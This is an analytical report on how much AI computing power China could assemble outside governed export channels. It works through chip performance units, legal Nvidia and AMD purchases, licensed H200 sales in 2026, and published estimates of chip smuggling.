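# Estimating the AI compute a state adversary could assemble outside governed channels

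## What is being counted, and in what unit

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Proposals for stronger rules would let companies sell new chips only to customers they have checked, or would build controls into the chips themselves, such as a mechanism that reports a chip's location. Measures like these don't cover chips that a state already has, smuggles in or makes for itself. A state with enough of those chips could keep building and running advanced AI systems despite the rules, so the effect of the rules depends heavily on how much computing power a determined state would still have if every new chip on the world market came under supervision.

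An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work in a neural network. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Google, Amazon and AMD design others, and Huawei leads in China. A single chip is of little use for building a large model, so developers use fast network connections to link thousands into a cluster that works on one problem. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which a cluster adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, which also requires chips.

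A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Speed multiplied by time gives the total. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 1.7 × 10^20 in a day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, that would take one H100 2.9 million days, or 100,000 of them 29 days. Real clusters run well below their peak speed, so training would take some multiple of that time.

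### Governed and ungoverned channels

A governed channel is a route by which chips or computing power reach a user under rules that let some authority see or limit their use. Sales under an export licence that sets conditions on the buyer are one example. Cloud services would be another if providers had to check who their customers are. The ungoverned pool is all the AI computing power a state could draw on that no authority can see or limit under such rules.

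Legal purchases can add to that pool. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, slow enough to stay within US limits, and sold it there until April 2025. Once an H20 was in a Chinese data center, American officials had no way under the rules to learn whether it was being used to recommend videos or train a military model, and controls built into future chips would not affect it. The same is true of the A100, an older Nvidia model that Chinese firms bought freely before October 2022.

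Licensed sales are harder to classify. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, opened a route for Chinese buyers to get the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. BIS (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review if the applicant meets certain conditions. These sales are formally governed, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged the guidelines tough and the enforcement weak in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. If nobody checks the conditions after delivery, a licensed H200 differs little in practice from an H20 that needed no licence, so an estimator has to decide whether to count it as governed.

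Compute in the ungoverned pool can come from four sources. A state's firms can buy foreign chips legally, smugglers can bring in banned chips, domestic companies can make their own, and firms can remotely rent computing power in data centers abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, divides its count this way, adding the chips inside China from the first three sources to those that Chinese users reach remotely.

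New rules could probably reveal more compute in the rental market than anywhere else. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would give a figure. It argues that customer checks should be compulsory, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, because a government needs the information even if it does not want to stop these rentals. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 now requires licences for some of them.

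Nearly all public work on the question concerns China, which is the main target of the US controls. China's purchases are also unusually easy to trace in company accounts, because from late 2022 Nvidia sold it special versions of its chips that were not sold in quantity anywhere else. The same method would work for another state, but the figures would not apply. A country without a chip industry would get no compute from the domestic channel, and rental would presumably make up a larger share of its total.

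### Stock, flow and possession

A stock is the number of chips that exist at a given date, and a flow is the number that arrive in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, gives both, and a reader can easily compare one country's stock with another's yearly purchases by mistake.

Adding up past sales gives the present stock only if the old chips still work. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, and ChinaTalk makes none for chips that have burned out. The error is small for the world as a whole because supply has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the latest two years would account for 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all the computing power ever sold. The missing deduction could matter more for a country whose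 supply has grown more slowly, because its stock is older.

Some chips that have left the factory are also not yet in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates the computing power of the leading American developers, assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between when Nvidia books a sale and when the chip enters service.

Location also separates owned stock from rented compute. Owned stock means working AI chips physically inside the country, however they got there. Rented compute means computing power that people use remotely in data centers abroad, which they do not possess and can lose. ChinaTalk counts clusters that Chinese companies have built for themselves in Southeast Asia as remote access, which is sensible because a foreign government could cut them off. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and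 Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's documentation, so renting is not in itself a sign of weakness. But when a state under export controls rents, its adversary may be able to end the contract.

### Two units for a chip's speed

A million chips can be a lot of computing power or rather little, depending on the model. Most estimates therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

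Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI uses 8 bits because inference now widely relies on that format, as does training at the major laboratories. It uses the "dense" speed, which leaves out the gain some chips can make by skipping zeros.

US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP):

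TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) to replace "bits × TOPS", after a company or trade body complained that the industry had no consistent meaning for "operations". TPP describes a single chip because it is used to decide whether that chip needs a licence, while H100-equivalents (H100e) are used to add up compute across many chips. The two usually rank chips in the same order, since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, and halving the bit length tends to double the speed. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so dividing any chip's TPP by 15,832 gives its approximate H100e.

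| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | about 12,500–12,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 36,000 |

The H20's row starts from a TPP of 2,368, which Epoch AI takes from the brokerage Bernstein. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion operations a second, which is 0.15 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. It therefore takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100.

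Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed of 780 to 800 trillion operations a second. For the B200, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia began shipping at the end of 2024, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. Multiplying that figure by 4 gives the TPP, and halving it gives the approximate 8-bit speed. Many estimates count a B200 as 2.5 H100e instead of 2.3 because most B200s go into Nvidia's GB200 systems, where the chip has a 10% higher rating. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the B200 at about three times the speed of the 910C, which fits the table.

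Both units rely on stated specifications, which are not always consistent for Chinese chips. For the Siyuan 590, a chip sold by the Beijing designer Cambricon, one press report gives a speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.26 H100e. Bernstein's TPP of 4,493 gives 0.28, and a 16-bit speed on a slide from a Cambricon co-founder's talk gives 0.35. The highest figure is about a third higher than the lowest, before accounting for any uncertainty in the number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, it is also unclear how well Huawei's chips and software match their stated speeds in use.

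### Arithmetic speed against memory bandwidth

H100e does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. In most AI chips, this memory is a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Bandwidth matters because a chip can multiply numbers only as fast as it can fetch them.

How much a chip's arithmetic speed matters depends on the job. Take a language model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in all. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. SemiAnalysis lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle for most of that time. The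 H20 is faster for a single user because its bandwidth of about 4 terabytes a second cuts the reading to 17.5 milliseconds. Its arithmetic is nearly seven times slower than the H100's but still takes only half a millisecond.

Training works differently, because the chip can process a large batch of tokens each time it reads the model's parameters. With 1,000 tokens at once, the arithmetic takes the H100 about 71 milliseconds and the H20 about 470. The time spent reading memory hardly matters here, so the H20 is slower than the H100 by roughly the ratio in its H100e rating.

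Commercial inference falls between these cases because a server handles many users together. In this simplified calculation, the H100 overtakes the H20 once about 45 requests share each reading of the model's weights. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip must also read back each user's conversation so far. ChinaTalk's judgement that the H20 is "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for serving inference is therefore right for only some workloads, and readers could not infer it from the H20's rating of 0.15.

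Nvidia's chips rank differently by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. The B200 is still first, at 8 terabytes a second. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, is second at 4.8, the H20 is third, and the H100 is last. A million H20s would be worth 150,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth.

American regulators have begun to use both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The January 2026 policy on licensed sales to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, while the B200 exceeds them.

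Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic speed. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li's index gives the GB300, a later Blackwell product, roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic tasks, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The links between chips account for part of this gap. The GB300, in a rack that connects 72 chips, has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

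No single factor corrects for this, because the right correction depends on the chip, the model and the number of users. Public estimates of China's computing power still use H100e for lack of a better unit, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. H100e is a reasonable guide to how much training a pool of chips could support, but it can badly understate how many copies of a finished model the pool could run, especially if the pool contains many H20s or the newest rented chips.

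### Medians, intervals and simulation

Companies seldom disclose how many chips they have sold, so estimators work from what they do disclose and track the resulting uncertainty. AMD, for example, has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI puts the price of its MI300X model at $10,000 to $15,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that revenue was exactly $5 billion and that AMD sold only the MI300X. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random price from that range, divides the revenue by it to get a number of chips, and repeats this many thousands of times (ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its estimate of smuggling). The median result for AMD would be 400,000 chips, and the middle 90% of results, called the 90% interval, would run from about 340,000 to 490,000. Real models draw a dozen inputs at once in the same way.

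A 90% interval is the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It is often lopsided. ChinaTalk's interval for all of China's computing power runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e around a median of 2.8 million, so it extends twice as far above the median as below it. An interval is only as good as the ranges used to calculate it, which are often a matter of judgement. Epoch AI, for example, describes its price range for the GB200 as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one. Epoch AI also leaves many of its figures unrounded because they add up slightly more accurately that way, so an estimate given to the last chip may still be wrong by half.

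## Foreign chips that China bought legally

According to an April 2026 count by ChinaTalk, Chinese companies had legally bought nearly 2 million foreign AI chips by early that year. Most were slow by design, so together they come to only about 460,000 H100e (90% interval 395,000 to 570,000). Nvidia sold almost all of them, and AMD sold the rest. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own cloud services, and ChinaTalk found no confirmed Chinese buyer for Intel's Gaudi line.

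### Purchases under successive US rules

Before US export controls began in October 2022, Chinese firms could buy the same AI chips as anyone else. The leading one was Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which has a little under a third of the H100's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100e, and about 3,000 of AMD's comparable MI250X. These are small numbers for two years of unrestricted trade, but demand was also low. The rush for AI chips began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the controls started.

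The rules that BIS issued in October 2022 required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed. Slower connections hamper training, because the thousands of chips in a cluster have to keep sharing results. H100e does not include connection speed, however, so an H800 counts as a full H100. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s (38,000 H100e) and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the gap. ChinaTalk considers both chips barely worse than the originals and blames the design of the controls for leaving them legal.

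In October 2023 BIS dropped its test of connection speed and began judging chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The main limit was 4,800, and a lower limit of 2,400 applied to many chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below the lower limit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. They make up three-quarters of all the chips in the count but, at 224,000 H100e, slightly less than half of the computing power. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s. In the summer of 2025 the US government agreed to allow H20 sales again under licence, but the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them.

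The 2023 rule kept China's legal purchases of AI chips roughly level, at least when measured by arithmetic speed. The A800 and H800 added about 155,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 12 months, or 13,000 a month. Over the next 18 months, the H20 added about 12,000 a month, while supply in the rest of the world grew several-fold.

AMD sold its own chip for the Chinese market, the MI308X, in much smaller numbers. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of them as 21,500 H100e, or 0.66 each, which looks too high. That rating implies a TPP of about 10,500, more than double the main limit, yet AMD could sell the chip without a licence until April 2025. If the MI308X were only as fast as the H20, which ChinaTalk treats as its counterpart, the 32,500 chips would be worth about 4,900 H100e. The total for legal purchases would fall by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4%.

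| Chip | When Chinese firms could buy it without a licence | Chips bought | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 13% |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 | 0.1% |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 48% |
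| AMD MI308X | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 | 5% |

### From company accounts to chip counts

ChinaTalk took these figures from Epoch AI's database of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says the database draws on earnings reports, other company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Nvidia does not publish how many H20s it sold, so an estimator has to work out Nvidia's quarterly revenue from the chip and divide it by the chip's price, as in the AMD example above.

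Nearly all H20s went to Chinese customers, so the estimator does not have to guess which country bought them, but their average price is uncertain. If it was 10% higher than assumed, the same revenue would have bought 9% fewer chips, or about 136,000 fewer. That is only 20,000 H100e, because each H20 counts as a small fraction of an H100.

The A100 count is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so the estimator has to estimate China's share as well as total sales. If Nvidia had sold a million A100s by October 2022, a Chinese share of 15% would mean 150,000 chips, and a share of 25% would mean 250,000. China's share cannot be calculated from Nvidia's accounts, which break down revenue by region and by line of business but not by chip model within each region.

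ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to this uncertainty about the A100, but other entries must contribute a good deal. If China had bought no A100s, the total would still be 400,000 H100e, which is above the bottom of the interval. A100s alone could bring the total to 570,000 only if China had bought about 540,000 of them, nearly three times the central figure. ChinaTalk's error bars also allow for an order of MI308Xs that Alibaba had placed but not yet received. Errors in the H20 count probably explain some of the rest.

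### H200 sales since December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. An H200 counts for nearly seven times as much as an H20, so fairly modest sales could change the total. ChinaTalk left the H200 out because the orders were still unconfirmed in April.

For each sale under the January policy, the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States.

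American officials have approved far more chips than China has received. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If every licensed chip were an H200, the licences would cover about 880,000 H100e, nearly twice all of China's earlier legal purchases.

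Reports differ on how many chips one customer may buy. Some put the cap at 75,000, the number Alibaba received permission for. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at up to 100,000 per company. Tencent's 150,000 is above both, but it also covers Tencent's subsidiaries, so it could be two allowances of 75,000.

The Chinese government has limited legal chip imports more tightly than the US government has. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first sizeable deliveries came in August, with about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach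 China in Small Shipments*). By then Beijing was granting import licences case by case. James reports that most of the chips the US had allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. For most of the chips that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology firms wanted the chips, but Beijing was reluctant to let the country depend more on American technology. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping to China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which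 includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

Nvidia's revenue offers a check on these reports. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, about 2% of its reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue. The two quarters together come to less than $3.3 billion, which would buy at most about 95,000 to 130,000 H200s, assuming a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip.

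The revenue is much too small for 600,000 chips, which would have had to sell for about $5,500 each. Epoch AI estimates that even AMD's MI300X, an older rival, costs $10,000 or more. Either Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the figure from the two unnamed sources is too high.

If the "several" companies in the press reports were at least three, Chinese companies had received 30,000 or more H200s by late 2026. Nvidia's revenue suggests they had bought no more than about 130,000. Adding these numbers to ChinaTalk's central figure puts legal purchases at roughly 490,000 to 590,000 H100e. The true figure for owned stock is probably in the lower part of that range, because some of the chips Nvidia had sold may have been among those waiting in Hong Kong. The chips in storage do not count as working chips yet, but if there really are 600,000 of them, Beijing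 could more than double the legal total by letting them in.

### Reliability and omissions

The estimate of legal purchases is still the least uncertain of the four. The top of ChinaTalk's interval is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with 2.7 times for its estimate of all the computing power available to China. The sellers are public companies that must report their revenue to investors, and until 2025 neither they nor their customers had much reason to hide a lawful sale. Smugglers have reason to hide their sales, and the owners of rented data centers seldom say who their customers are.

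This applies more to chips bought before 2026 than to the H200. The gap between 30,000 and 130,000 H200s is 100,000 H100e, more than half the width of ChinaTalk's interval for the earlier chips. Better data may come soon, because exporters need a licence for every H200 and the House committee has shown it is willing to publish the records. But a licence shows only what a company may ship, so an estimator would also need Chinese import records or Nvidia's delivery figures.

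ChinaTalk's count also leaves out some hardware that Chinese firms bought legally. It excludes orders for AMD's MI325X, which had the same unresolved regulatory status as H200 orders at the time of the count. It also excludes Nvidia's smaller data center chips, such as the L20, which was designed for China alongside the H20, and the gaming cards that some firms use for AI. Adding these chips would raise the total, although most are slow and poorly suited to large training runs. Accounting for wear, which ChinaTalk does not do, would lower it, since the oldest A100s are now about six years old.

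## Smuggled chips

Nvidia's accounts are of little use for estimating smuggling, because they record a chip that ends up in China illegally as an ordinary sale to a customer somewhere else. Estimators work from court cases, press investigations and the market for banned chips inside China, and have to guess how much these sources miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public attempt, estimates a total of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is more than the 460,000 H100e ChinaTalk counted in legal purchases, but much less certain, since the top of the interval is over five times the bottom.

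Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain abroad and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale and estimates each separately. The two estimates should roughly agree, since they cover the same chips. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Known cases of diversion

Epoch AI started with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. The other ten range from six chips to about 10,000.

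Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people at the company, including a co-founder, over servers worth $2.5 billion. They allege that the servers went to an intermediary that could not have used so many, and that most of them ended up in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, checks this against Thailand's data center capacity. A company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in all. But the indictment gives a specific figure only for servers it says reached China in April and May 2025, worth $510 million. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth got there.

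The Megaspeed evidence is weaker. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and it imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as missing. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, so Epoch models the share that went there as anywhere from none to all of them.

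According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were in those warehouses. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

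Court proceedings may eventually narrow both ranges. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026), and the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026 (i24NEWS, *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors have also asked Nvidia for information about both cases (The Jerusalem Post, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*). A source told Reuters that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness (Reuters via AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026).

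### From known cases to a total

To get from the list of cases to a total, an estimator has to correct for allegations that are wrong and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share of the allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate (90% interval 61% to 94%) and that about 24.5% of smuggling has come to light. Applying these figures to all 282,000 H100e on the list gives 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245, or about 920,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own median estimate for diversion is much lower, at 530,000 H100e (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million).

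Most of the difference comes from the ranges for individual cases, which lower the listed total before the general corrections apply. At the midpoints of their ranges, the Supermicro case counts for three-quarters of its listed value, or 106,000 H100e, and Megaspeed for half, or about 55,000. Adding 30,000 for the other cases gives 191,000 instead of 282,000, and the formula then raises this to about 625,000. Similar discounts on the smaller cases, or ranges weighted towards their lower ends, could explain the remaining difference of 95,000.

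Each H100e on the list adds about 3.3 H100e to the estimate (0.8 ÷ 0.245 = 3.27). The missing Megaspeed chips could therefore add between 0 and 360,000 H100e, depending on what was in a few warehouses.

The detection rate matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into other hidden crimes, which suggests that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers chip smuggling easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace that person's earlier deals.

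Seizures would be a much worse guide to the scale of smuggling. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million on suspicion of export violations, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At about $31,000 a chip, the average price in the Supermicro case, that is roughly 390 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to about 770 smuggled chips a day.

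The true detection rate could be higher or lower than 24.5%. Investigators probably notice a billion-dollar operation more readily than a small one, so the share of chips they have traced could be well above the share of smugglers they have caught. But investigations can stay secret for a long time. American officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the case public, and similar cases may be under way now.

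The table below shows how the total changes with the detection rate. The middle column applies the 80% accuracy figure to the full list. The right-hand column starts from 130,000 H100e, the amount that Epoch AI's median implies has been detected, after all its discounts (530,000 × 0.245).

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Total from the full list (H100e) | Total after Epoch AI's discounts (H100e) |
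|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 530,000 |
| 33% | 680,000 | 390,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 160,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for the detection rate of 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60% in a footnote. It probably used 60% in its model, because the footnote's median matches that interval. Estimators often describe uncertain quantities with a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval. For 10% and 60% that is 24.5%, exactly the median in the footnote, while 10% and 80% would give 28%. Using 80% instead of 60% would mainly affect the bottom of the range for the total, lowering it from about 220,000 H100e to 160,000.

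### Sellers inside China

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, so it doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling cases. Dealers advertise, and some talk to reporters, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. Epoch AI took the method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

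The estimate of the number of sellers comes mostly from two newspaper investigations in the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers for that year. Reported volumes vary far more. Many sellers told the Journal they had dozens of chips a month, while one dealer described a single order for 2,000. The model uses a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller.

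If both ranges are lognormal, the medians are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips in all. Some buyers import chips without going through a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the flow. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 chips for 2024. This is too low because a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller, well above the median. Using the average gives nearly 250,000. Much of the resale estimate depends on the size of the biggest dealers, and reporters have seen few of them.

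Epoch AI's model assumes that volumes differ from seller to seller but that all sellers have good or bad years together. This assumption affects the width of the range. Drawing each seller's volume independently would make the range too narrow, because high and low draws would largely cancel across 75 sellers, while applying a single draw to all of them would make it too wide.

Reporters published fewer counts of sellers in 2025, so the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers for that year. It also allows for larger dealers between April and July, when Chinese buyers were looking for substitutes for the banned H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in those months and that one dealer accounted for almost $400 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000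 to 2.3 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes a rough check on the resale market, based on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same chips, and some may have none. Even so, 100,000 chips for sale at one time would be consistent with a market that handles one or two hundred thousand a year.

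### Blending the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing a random total from each and taking a weighted average. It gives diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. With that weighting, an average of 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale would be below 615,000, but the median of the combined estimate is 660,000.

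To see why, suppose each side gave equal odds to 200,000, 600,000 and 1.8 million, so that both medians were 600,000. Averaging one draw from each side gives nine equally likely results: 200,000, 400,000 twice, 600,000, 1 million twice, 1.2 million twice and 1.8 million. The median is now 1 million, because a high draw raises the average by more than a low draw reduces it. The spread also narrows. The chance of a result as low as 200,000 falls from one in three to one in nine, because both draws have to be low, and the chance of 1.8 million falls by the same amount.

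Averaging this way makes sense if the two estimates are independent measurements whose errors partly cancel. The diversion and resale estimates are only partly independent, because both rely on press investigations and some of the chips reporters saw for sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro case. An estimator who was unsure which method to trust could instead pick one of the two at random for each draw. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would be nearly as wide as those of the separate estimates.

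This choice affects confidence in the lower end of the range. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100e. But if its two estimates are roughly lognormal, the chance of a total below 300,000 is about 20% under the diversion estimate and 11% under the resale estimate. It is around 5% only under the blended estimate.

### Earlier estimates and the mix of chips

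CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,500 to 780,000. Its simulation covers small orders through resellers and large orders through cloud companies outside China that send some of their hardware on to China. ChinaTalk used the 140,000 median, counted each chip as one H100e, and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e.

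Epoch AI compared the estimates year by year, both in chips and in H100e. It gives the CNAS estimate as 136,000 chips, slightly below the rounded figure CNAS published.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

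The last column depends on which chips each estimator assumed were smuggled. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were slower A100s, while Epoch AI put the H100 and H200 share at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, which count for roughly 2.5 H100e each. ChinaTalk's ratio of 1.44 corresponds to about 30% Blackwells if the rest were as fast as an H100.

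The mix of chips explains nearly half of the gap between the 2025 estimates. At ChinaTalk's ratio of H100e per chip, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would equal about 404,000 H100e instead of 480,000. That accounts for 76,000 of the 168,000 H100e gap, and the other 92,000 comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count.

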